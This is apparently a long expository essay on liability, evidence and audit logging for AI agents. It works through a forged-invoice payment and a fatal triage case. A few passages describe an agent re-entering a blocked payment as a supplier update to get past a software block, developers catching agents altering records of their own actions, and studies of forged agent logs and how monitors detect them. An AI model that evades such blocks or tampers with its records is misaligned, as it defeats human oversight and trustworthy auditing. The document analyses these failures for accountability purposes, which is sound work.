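### How courts have treated such evidence

The taxi case is a simplified version of *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a Massachusetts court refused to hold a bus company liable because the evidence showed at most that the "mathematical chances" favoured the claim. Thomson notes that the evidence contained no statistics. The plaintiff had shown that a negligently driven bus caused her harm on Main Street and that only the defendant had a franchise to run a bus line there. In Thomson's view, the court found a causal connection lacking.

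Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, finds that courts in several countries have demanded evidence specific to the individual case. Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a statistical simulation was not conclusive for an individual case. In the American *Shonubi* litigation, a federal appeals court required "specific" evidence, and the trial judge complied but complained that this rule had no basis in law. English appeal judges have said both that DNA alone is not enough for a conviction and that no principle stops a jury from considering a case that depends only on DNA. Kotsoglou concludes that the choice of whether to require specific evidence is political, because it depends on how much a legal system values treating people as individuals.

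American courts rely on statistics more often than the philosophers' examples suggest. Krauss reports that appeals courts have uniformly rejected the argument that a DNA match alone cannot support a conviction. Courts have also accepted statistics as sufficient in employment discrimination cases and in suits over toxic waste. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let workers at a meat plant use average times to prove their claims for unpaid time spent putting on protective gear. According to Krauss, courts tend to accept such evidence when individualised evidence is impossible to get and injured people would otherwise receive nothing.

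That tendency could matter for AI agents, because the company that runs an agent largely decides whether individualised evidence will exist. Ross warns that companies could have an incentive to skip precautions if they know nobody will be able to trace the resulting harm to any one of them. A company that escaped liability for lack of evidence would also have little reason to keep good records. Courts can counter this. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point to precedents for drawing conclusions against a party that could have supplied missing information, and for holding companies liable for unreasonable record-keeping. Under those precedents, a hospital that deleted the patient's conversation with the agent could not defend itself by saying that her family has only an error rate.

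### When a computed probability is individualised

Schmidt and colleagues use two pieces of software from American courts to test the claim that statistics are never individualised. One is COMPAS, which estimates how likely a convicted person is to commit another crime. A judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because COMPAS rated his risk as high. Schmidt and colleagues object that the score only shows how often people with similar characteristics reoffend, so if Loomis never committed another crime, that would need no special explanation. By contrast, a relative who had watched him take harder drugs and get into more serious trouble for years could provide individualised evidence, because if he suddenly changed for the better, that would need an explanation.

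The other program is TrueAllele, which compares DNA samples. Martell Chubbs became a suspect in a murder from 1977 because his DNA matched a trace from the scene, and no other evidence linked him to it. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues take 800,000 men as the pool of possible suspects and calculate a probability of more than 99.9999999999% that the DNA was his. Smith himself thinks that his account would rule out convictions based on a DNA match alone, since even an extremely unlikely coincidence can just happen. They disagree, and argue that such a match is individualised if it meets these conditions:

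1. There is a fact about this case that needs explaining, here the match between two samples.
2. The defendant's guilt explains that fact better than any rival account. If Chubbs left the trace, one cause explains both samples. If he did not, two unrelated people happen to have the same profile.
3. The chance of such a coincidence is so small that the rival account is clearly worse. A match that leaves a 5% probability that someone else was the source does not qualify, because an accidental match would then be unremarkable.

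Red Cab's market share does not prove that one of its taxis caused the accident, because it does not make a red taxi a better explanation of the accident than a green one. Schmidt and colleagues do not say how improbable a coincidence must be, and they allow that the threshold may be vague and vary with the context. This is a weakness, because the same DNA trace can fall on either side of the threshold. In Chubbs's case, an earlier laboratory had put the chance of a random match at one in 10,000. In a pool of 800,000 men, about 80 others would then match, and the probability that Chubbs was the source would be about 1%. Schmidt and colleagues assume that TrueAllele's figure is correct, but its code was a trade secret and the defence could not examine it. Chubbs pleaded no contest, so no jury weighed the figure.

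Most numbers that come with AI agents resemble the COMPAS score. A fraud detector that gives the forged invoice a 95% probability of being fake has used details of this invoice, but only to place it among similar ones, just as COMPAS used 137 items of information about Loomis. A match between digital fingerprints would be more like the DNA. If the invoice file has the same long fingerprint as a file on a suspect's laptop, a coincidence is practically impossible, and the best explanation is that they are copies of one file. But the match would show only where the file had been, not whether the agent was at fault for paying.

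### Fault in the decision and fault in deployment

A company or hospital can be at fault for deploying an agent even if the agent followed its instructions perfectly. It is at fault if, given what it knew or should have found out, it should not have put the system to this use with these safeguards. Deployment is a policy that covers many cases, so error rates are the right kind of evidence for judging it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the examples of an automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots and a diagnostic tool that reduces deaths. Such figures can justify using the system, but any one landing may still have gone wrong through a fault that needs investigating.

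Sometimes only statistics can reveal an agent's fault. A triage agent might advise women to stay at home slightly more often than men with the same symptoms. Each decision could look defensible, and the bias would appear only across thousands of patients.

In the payment case, the company's own tests are evidence against its decision to deploy, because they could not rule out a risk high enough to make a $20 phone call to the supplier worthwhile. If the company let the agent pay new accounts without a call, it took a risk that its evidence did not justify, even if every invoice had been genuine. Another company might require the call and test its agent thoroughly, but the agent might still skip the call once. That company could be blameless for deploying the agent even though the payment was faulty.

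A high error rate that the company measures after the loss shows that the agent was unreliable. It shows that the company was at fault for deploying the agent only if the company could reasonably have measured the rate beforehand.

The family must still connect fault in deployment to the particular harm, and an error rate can help. The hospital's sets left out the right urgency level for 41% of patients with unusual complaints, or 410 in 1,000. If the hospital could easily have reduced this to 5%, or 50 in 1,000, by calibrating that group separately, then at least 360 of the 410 misses (88%) would be due to its choice not to do so. If the dead patient had an unusual complaint and her set left out the right level, that choice probably explains the omission. The family would also have to show that a better set would have changed the agent's advice, and that different advice would have saved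 her.

The 88% is a bare statistic, but the family does not use it to prove the hospital's fault. The hospital is like the asbestos employers, whose negligence was already clear, rather than Red Cab. A court that accepted the reasoning in *Fairchild* would have grounds to accept the 88% too, though asbestos claims were an exception to the usual rules and judges may not want to extend that exception.

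Strict liability makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was at fault. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider statistical evidence well suited to this system, provided that bad outcomes can be defined in advance.

"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" (2017) recommends judging a decision by asking for an explanation of it. The explanation should show what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases ended differently. The paper is optimistic that investigators can answer these questions by varying the inputs, because AI systems compute reproducibly. This is harder than the paper suggests for agents built on language models, which often give different outputs for the same input. But some faults are visible without any experiment. Suppose a rule required an agent to compare a payee's new account number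 with the old one before paying. If the trace of the agent's actions is complete and contains no such comparison, the payment was faulty whatever the agent's error rate.

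## Who answers when several parties shaped the decision

Even if everyone agrees that the agent's payment was faulty, someone still has to answer for it. The agent cannot, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. That leaves the people and companies that built the agent, set it up, used it or approved what it did. Each controlled part of the decision and could foresee some of what might go wrong.

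### What each party controlled and could foresee

In the payment case, five parties besides the fraudster helped to shape the transfer:

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model was trained to react to suspicious documents | That customers would let the model handle invoices, some of them forged |
| Agent provider | The agent's instructions, tools and built-in checks | Invoices with changed bank details, a common kind of fraud |
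| Company | Spending limits, and whether a new account required a phone call | That someone might imitate one of its suppliers |
| Employee who approved the invoice | Whether this invoice reached the agent | That the account had changed, if he compared it with the old one |
| Bank | Whether to carry out the transfer | That the payee's name did not match the account, if it checked |

The developer may have error rates from millions of runs, but it never saw the invoice. The employee did, but he probably didn't know how often the agent misses a forgery, and he may have approved the invoice quickly because he expected the agent to catch any problem.

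In the triage case, the hospital chose the 95% target and let the agent recommend the most probable level of care. The agent's provider decided which questions it asks before answering, and the developer trained the model. The hospital had decided that no clinician needed to check the advice, so none did. The patient controlled what she typed and whether she stayed at home, but she had asked the agent because she could not judge the urgency herself.

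It can also be unclear who controlled a rule. If the company's policy on new accounts exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, it may have no owner, version history or record of tests. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated burden of such rules "rule debt". They argue that the customer remains responsible for decisions made under these rules, even though it has lost the controls its older software provided.

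### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible. One example is a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will approach optimal behaviour in the long run, but it cannot predict or control what a lift will do in a given situation. If responsibility requires that kind of control, the manufacturer isn't responsible, and the lift cannot be held responsible either. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that society would have to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

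The payment agent resembles the lift, since its tests support a claim about the average but not about the next invoice. However, a company that lets an agent pay new accounts without a check knows that a forged invoice may get through, even if it can't predict which one or when. Negligence law usually requires only that this kind of error be foreseeable. Matthias also had in mind machines that change their own rules during use. The models behind most current agents don't retrain themselves between tasks, although stored memories can change how an agent behaves, as they did with Lobstar Wilde.

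The philosopher Peter Königs argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps may exist but need not worry us much. He holds that a gap can arise only in accidents where nobody was careless or malicious. If the manufacturer, programmer or operator was negligent, that party is to blame however autonomous the machine was. Champagne (2025) quotes this argument in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* to dispute it. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises Königs's position as the view that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme shows how an institution might do so, since it pays for injuries without requiring anyone to prove fault.

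Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is bad by definition. Königs anticipated this and said that, if gaps are defined that way, he would deny that they exist, so this part of the dispute is mostly about words. Champagne also argues that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous machine will do. But he means autonomy in a sense close to free will, and says that a machine was not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular act. The payment agent is not autonomous in that sense, because people wrote its instructions and gave it access to the account.

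Königs's reply works better for the company, whose $48,000 an insurer can repay, than for the patient's family. A compensation fund cannot replace the patient, and her family may want someone to explain the decision and admit a mistake.

### Error rates and chance as excuses

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems: many people contribute to a system, developers dismiss errors as inevitable bugs, people blame the computer, and companies own software but refuse liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

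In one hypothetical case, a system detects tumours with 94% accuracy, as its engineers promised. When it misses a patient's tumour, the engineers can reply that it is performing as expected. If she objects that this answer is about the system as a whole, the engineers can call the error a bug. If she rejects that too, they can go back to the overall rate.

The hospital could use its 95% in the same way. But somebody chose to accept a 5% error rate when the hospital calibrated the system. A lower rate would have meant fewer misses but larger sets. The choice may have been reasonable, but whoever made it should be able to defend it to the family.

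Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that developers can blame chance for harm, because changing only the order of the training data can make a model noticeably better or worse at detecting tumours. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects such variation with the legal idea of an arbitrary decision, which can violate due process.

The company that deploys an agent can reduce the risk of chance errors. Suppose the agent pays the forged invoice in only 3 of 200 runs, or 1.5%. If the company had required two independent runs to agree before paying a new account, the chance of a wrong payment would have been about 0.02%. A second run would hardly help if the agent pays in 190 of 200 runs, but then nobody could attribute the wrong payment to chance.

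### The Accountability Horizon

In a preprint of April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than Matthias and claim to prove that nobody can properly allocate responsibility once agents are autonomous enough. They model a group of humans and AI agents who influence one another. An accountability framework divides the responsibility for each type of outcome among the members of the group, and it must satisfy four axioms:

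- **Attributability:** a member bears responsibility only if its actions affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability that it could have given to the outcome, based on its own action and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

In this framework, an agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. An agent with 0.8 on the first and 0.7 on the second scores 0.56. Λ is the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents involved.

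The theorem applies only if there is a feedback loop that includes both a human and an AI agent. For example, a doctor might correct a diagnostic agent and then read its new output. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take an outcome that only the members of the loop affect. By attributability, they must bear all the responsibility for it.
2. Each member's forecast depends on an AI agent whose behaviour is partly unpredictable. According to the paper, no member can therefore give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ, so no share can exceed 1 − Λ.
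3. If the smallest such loop has |C_min| members, their shares add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

That last expression is the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three, it is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.70, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility and all three together at most 90%, so no one bears at least 10% of it. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

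Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 artificial groups at random. The unassigned share of responsibility was zero in every group with Λ below the threshold, and above zero in every group with a feedback loop and Λ above the threshold. But their program computed that share with the formula from the proof, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems. Their two examples with feedback loops, a hospital and a trading firm, have Λ values of 0.175 and 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.67. They had to raise the trading agents' autonomy to produce a case above it.

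The theorem does not apply to the payment, because the invoice went from the employee to the agent and then to the bank without a loop. The triage conversation forms a loop, because the patient and the agent responded to each other. The threshold for a loop with two members is 0.5, so an agent that scored 0.56 would exceed it. The patient and the agent could then each bear at most 44% of the responsibility and the hospital would bear none, which would leave at least 12% left over.

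That result is absurd, and it comes from a gap in the proof. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that outsiders cannot affect the loop's outcome because an outsider's action does not change the rules the members follow. But it can change the information they apply those rules to. If the hospital gives the agent different instructions, the agent gives different advice. The proof therefore works only if no outsider influences the loop, and few agents that companies deploy are in such a loop.

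The foreseeability bound causes a more basic problem, because serious harm is usually unlikely beforehand. Suppose again that 4% of comparable patients die if they are sent home. A doctor who knew this and sent the patient home could bear at most 4% of the responsibility for her death. If four people shared the decision and each knew the same figure, they could bear at most 16% between them. So the foreseeability bound contradicts completeness even without an AI or a feedback loop. The paper's claim that a legitimate framework always exists below the threshold has the same weakness, because its proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 100%.

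### Liability without individual foresight

Strict liability is one of several long-standing legal rules that do not limit a party's share to what it could predict. Two others are:

- **Vicarious liability** makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.
- **Joint and several liability** makes each of several defendants liable for the whole loss, although the claimant can collect it only once.

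None of the three rules includes the foreseeability bound, so the theorem does not apply to them. Under joint and several liability, the shares can also add up to more than 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that giving up individual foresight removes the contradiction, and they cite joint and several liability as a precedent for holding groups accountable. Their argument is therefore more about blame than liability.

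Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms that many people helped to cause. It moves the cost of bad luck from the victim to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Vicarious liability is harder to apply, because it normally requires a wrong by an employee, and software cannot legally commit one. A court would have to extend the rule by analogy or treat the agent's act as the company's own.

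Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, keep foresight as a condition but not as a limit. They measure each party's causal contribution as

P(harm in the actual run) − P(harm if the party's decisions are removed)

A party bears responsibility in proportion to its contribution if a reasonable actor in its position would have foreseen the harm, and bears none otherwise. Institutions such as standards bodies, certifiers or compensation schemes bear the rest if they could have closed this gap in responsibility and failed to. Because the test is what a party should have known, a company cannot avoid responsibility by staying ignorant.

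The formula fails when two parties make the same mistake. Suppose either of two employees can release a payment, and both approve a forged invoice. Removing one approval changes nothing, because the other is enough, so under the formula neither employee contributed to the loss. Even where the formula works, it needs the same counterfactual probabilities that are hard to establish for a single run.

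### What European law provides

The EU's AI Liability Directive never became law, although Hu and colleagues also write as if it were in force. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

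The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) remains in force. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so the date the triage agent entered service could affect the outcome of a lawsuit.

The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software, which covers AI systems. The patient's family could sue the agent's provider and, if the model itself was defective, its developer as the maker of a component. Each would be liable for the whole loss. A hospital that built the agent for its own use would count as a manufacturer too. The directive also helps claimants with evidence:

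1. If the family shows enough to make its claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
3. If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it.

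The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. For example, the provider might argue that, assuming admission never harms anyone, the probability that it would have saved the patient was only 37.5%. A defendant can also escape liability by showing that science could not have revealed the defect at the time, which is much harder than showing that the company itself did not foresee it.

The family would also have to show that bad advice can make a product defective. The directive does not treat mere information as a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* that harmful health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper defective. The argument for liability is stronger for a triage agent, because its function is to give safe advice, but courts have not yet decided this question under the new directive.

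The company that lost $48,000 gets no help from it. The directive compensates only natural persons, and it does not cover purely financial losses.

Some duties in the EU's AI Act could preserve evidence, though the Act does not provide compensation. High-risk AI systems must record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act's high-risk list includes emergency patient triage but not invoice payment. People significantly affected by a decision based on a listed system can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

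These logging duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for the rest. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so patients probably cannot rely on it before those rules start either. It is also unclear whether a dead patient's family could use it.

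### Whether the agent's transfer was authorised

The company might try to get the money back from its bank. In the United States, most electronic transfers between businesses fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which treats a payment order as authorised if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under the law of agency. Because the company gave the agent access to its account to pay invoices, the transfer was almost certainly authorised, even though a forgery prompted it. The company would bear the loss unless it could recover the money from someone else.

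The result may be the same even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Suppose the company had told the agent never to pay more than $25,000. The bank would see only a valid order from its customer's system. If the company and the bank had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the bank could usually treat the order as the company's own. But a bank loses that protection if it ignores a customer's written instruction restricting which orders it may accept. The company should therefore set the limit with its bank as well as in the agent's instructions.

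American consumers have more protection against unauthorised transfers, but they generally lose it if they gave account access to the person who made the transfer. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to someone who gave an agent their login details, though the rule was written with people in mind.

In the EU, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank, which could include consent through an agent. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account and warn the payer of a mismatch before a transfer. This check could have exposed the forged invoice if the agent or a person had acted on the warning. Businesses can opt out of the check for batches of payments, and a company that pays invoices automatically may have done so.

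Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to reimburse many consumers, charities and very small businesses tricked into authorising a transfer, up to £85,000. It is unclear whether the rule also applies when a fraudster deceives the customer's AI agent but not the customer.

### Liability for one automated statement

The clearest judgment on a single answer from an automated system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, and he kept a screenshot of the answer. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page of its website explained.

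Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

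Moffatt did not have to prove how often the chatbot made mistakes to win. The screenshot showed what the chatbot had told him, and the website showed that it was wrong. The tribunal also did not need to identify which company behind the chatbot had made the mistake, because the airline had presented the answer to its customer as its own. However, the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal did not examine how the chatbot worked. A company with evidence of careful testing might have a better defence against a finding of negligence.

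A British case comes closer to the triage decision, although it involved no computer. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an emergency department receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable for the misleading information, even though the receptionist had no medical role. On that reasoning, a hospital could hardly avoid liability merely because software gave the advice. The patient's family would still have to prove negligence and causation. Darnley proved causation because the trial judge found that he would have stayed if he had known the true waiting time, and would then have recovered almost fully.

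If a clinician had approved the advice to stay at home, a court would ask what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude that American law gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm standard care. A doctor who follows unusual AI advice can be liable if it harms the patient, while one who gives standard care instead is usually not liable, even if the AI was right. So if a nurse had approved the advice even though the patient reported crushing chest pain, she could not defend herself by pointing to the agent's 95% figure.

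### Contractual caps on liability

Contracts between the companies often determine who finally bears the loss. Under a cap of twelve months' fees, like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms, a company that pays the agent's provider $1,000 a month could recover at most $12,000 from it. If the provider pays the model's developer $200 a month for this customer's use, it could recover at most $2,400 from the developer under the same kind of cap, even if a flaw in the model caused the whole loss.

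Consumer terms can be even stricter. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 for users outside Europe limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months. Someone who used its free chatbot for medical advice could therefore recover at most $100 from the company, unless a court refused to enforce the limit.

Many legal systems restrict such caps when someone dies or is injured. In Britain, a business cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The Product Liability Directive likewise prevents manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to injured people. The hospital's contract with the agent's provider therefore could not cap the family's claim under the directive. The contract could still limit what the hospital recovers from the provider if the family sues the hospital for negligence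 instead.

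## The record needed to judge one decision

Any dispute over the $48,000 will depend on the record of that one run. If the trace doesn't show the agent comparing the new account number with the old one, the company can conclude that the agent skipped this check only if a completed check would have appeared in the trace. Nobody can record the missing details once the money is gone, so the company has to decide what to record before the agent makes its first payment.

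### The five dimensions in the payment case

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions of auditability from the parts of a full audit verdict: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence.

Action recoverability means that the record describes each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log entry might show only that the agent called the transfer tool at 10:42 and that the call succeeded. Without the amount and the account number, this record of the payment is almost useless. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions in the record and the share of necessary details it includes for each one.

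Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes the stages around an action, such as approvals, retries and handovers between agents. Suppose the payment software first blocked the $48,000 payment because the account was new, and the agent then entered the account as an update to the supplier's details and tried again. A log that contained only the second attempt would make this look like a routine payment. A log without an approval could mean either that nobody approved the payment or that the software does not log approvals. Entries that mark the start and end of each stage might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues regard it as an open problem.

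Policy checkability means that an auditor can tell from the record whether the agent followed a rule. The company's log may show every step of the run but not which account the company had on file for the supplier that day. The auditor then can't tell whether the account was new, so she can't apply a rule about new accounts.

Assigning responsibility requires a record of every step from the person who started the task to the tool that acted. For example, one agent might read an invoice and pass it to a second agent, which uses another vendor's plug-in to verify the account. If the plug-in wrongly approves the account but the log names only the second agent, the company will not discover the plug-in's error.

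Evidence integrity protects the record against later changes. If employees can edit the log, one of them could add an approval after the loss, and the agent's provider would have little reason to trust the rest of it. Nian and colleagues consider a verdict incomplete or untrustworthy if any of the five is missing, but they do not formally prove that the five are enough.

### When the verdict is undecidable

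Suppose the company requires a person to approve every payment to a new account. An auditor needs to know which account received the money, which account was on file, who approved the payment and when. *Auditable Agents* states in Proposition 1 that if a rule needs a field that is missing from every log entry that could help decide the rule, the verdict is "undecidable", however long the log is.

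Nian and colleagues count a rule as decidable only if the relevant log entries together supply every field it needs, so a rule is undecidable if even one of those fields is missing from all of them. They admit that this one-step proof is not a deep result. But it means that whoever designs the log's format also determines which rules anyone can check later, so the company should write its rules first and design the log to fit them.

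The definition is slightly too strict. Suppose a rule forbids payments above $25,000 and also requires approval for every payment. A record that shows a transfer of $48,000 proves a violation, even if it has no field for approvals. Yet under the definition, the whole rule is undecidable. The company can avoid this by writing two separate rules. The proposition also covers only rules that a machine can check, which excludes "pay only genuine invoices".

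Sometimes a record has the right field, but the entry has been lost. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an invented example of an agent that emails documents for a firm. The firm requires prior approval for each email, but the server that stores approvals has lost its log for one hour. An email from that hour has no approval in any surviving record. Zhao and colleagues argue that an auditor should not report a violation, because someone may have approved the email. A missing approval proves a violation only if the record that should contain it is complete for that period. The lost log is a separate record-keeping failure. Even when an auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule, a court may still decide a lawsuit by holding the gap against the party that should have kept the record.

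A recorded approval can also be insufficient. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's log shows a user apparently confirming in the chat window before the agent emails a file to a press address. But the firm's rule requires an approval from a separate server, and that approval must name the recipient and the exact file. The server has no such approval, so the email broke the rule.

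The employee who approved the forged invoice raises the same problem. He may have approved paying the supplier $48,000 without specifying an account. To show that he approved this transfer, the record must tie his approval to the amount and the account number. Even then, it would not show whether he noticed that the account was new. Zhao and colleagues would accept one approval for a listed batch of actions, because people who must approve every action separately may stop paying attention.

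### How close current systems come

Nian and colleagues report three kinds of measurement. They first used a program called Agent Audit to search the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects, without running the agents. The program found 617 security problems and classified 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model.

These findings are only indirect evidence about records. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to keep trustworthy logs, but they did not count missing log entries. Some of the 617 may be false alarms. When they scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the program, an automatic filter marked 615 of the 680 findings as probably false, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

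A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it takes effect and checks it against rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed record of the decision. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks chosen for the test, though that is a small set, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. This suggests that a company can't reasonably blame a missing record on the delay that logging would cause.

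The third set of experiments tests what an auditor can recover without logs. The software slightly shifts each agent's word choices as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the key can estimate which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens correctly. After the researchers removed all agent names, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5% at identifying the agents, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods.

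This only works if the pattern was in the text from the start, and it can't show whether an agent broke a rule. It would be of little use in the payment case, where the company needs to know which checks the agent ran, not which agent wrote a sentence. Nian and colleagues developed all three tools and have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

### What hash chains and signatures prove

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also depends on the one before it:

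hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

If someone later changes the account number in entry 7, the entry no longer matches its hash. Correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 8, and so on to the end of the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that uses this method. A checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

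But someone with full control of the log can change entry 7 and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will pass the check. To detect this, someone else must hold a copy of the log's most recent hash from before the change. For example, if the company sent that hash to its auditor every evening, the auditor would notice any later change to entries from before that evening. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs its own append-only log.

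A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed an entry and that the entry has not changed since. Anyone with the matching public key can check this without access to the company's systems. Signing an old log cannot reveal changes made before it was signed.

A hospital may need to prove that one entry is in its log without revealing other patients' records. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses a Merkle tree for this. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole log. To prove that one of 10,000 entries belongs to the log, the hospital shows only that entry and 14 hashes totaling 448 bytes. Zhang's system took less than 1.3 milliseconds to process a typical action. It does not protect against a user with full control of the computer, who could rebuild the entire log.

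None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident logging system and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the system can protect only the events that reach it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a hash chain on deliberately false records. They made a coding agent's harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The chain verified all 28 records.

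Gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several, the harness rejects them and records neither the calls nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason. The rejected calls never took effect, but an attempt to pay a fraudster would matter to an investigator even if it failed. Developers have also caught agents altering records of their own actions.

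### A second record

Careful reading is a poor way to detect such problems. Dai and colleagues made a single careful change to each of 115 records, then asked AI models and people whether a given record had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

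The researchers got much better results by also logging the traffic between the harness and the model outside the harness, then comparing the two records. On coding runs with GPT-5.5, with all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Yet none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models did most of that examination by reading source code, though two models from different companies agreed on this finding.

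The company's bank statement is already an outside record of the amount and the receiving account, but it can't show whether the agent looked up the supplier's old account number first. The company needs the supplier database to keep its own log of who read what to check that. In the triage case, the patient's phone may hold a copy of the conversation.

How much independent evidence someone needs depends on the claim. Zhao and colleagues point out that one well-documented exception can refute a statement such as "a person approves every payment". Confirming the statement requires evidence that no payment is missing from the record. The agent's own log cannot provide this, no matter how many signatures it has.

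### Action certificates

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes collecting the evidence about each high-risk action in one document, an action certificate. Its format does not depend on the software that runs the agent. For the $48,000 payment, the control software would build the certificate at five checkpoints:

1. Before the transfer, it determines whether the rules allow the payment, forbid it or require approval.
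2. It opens a certificate that identifies the agent, the purpose of the payment and the authority behind it.
3. It records what the agent assumes, for instance that the supplier has changed banks.
4. If the rules require approval, it waits for a person's decision and records who made it and when.
5. After the transfer, it adds the outcome and closes the certificate.

The recorded assumption could be especially useful in the payment case, because the company could compare it with the supplier's file and see where the run went wrong. The certificate also shows where the action is directed and whether it can be reversed. Blocked payments have certificates too, so an investigator could see an earlier failed attempt.

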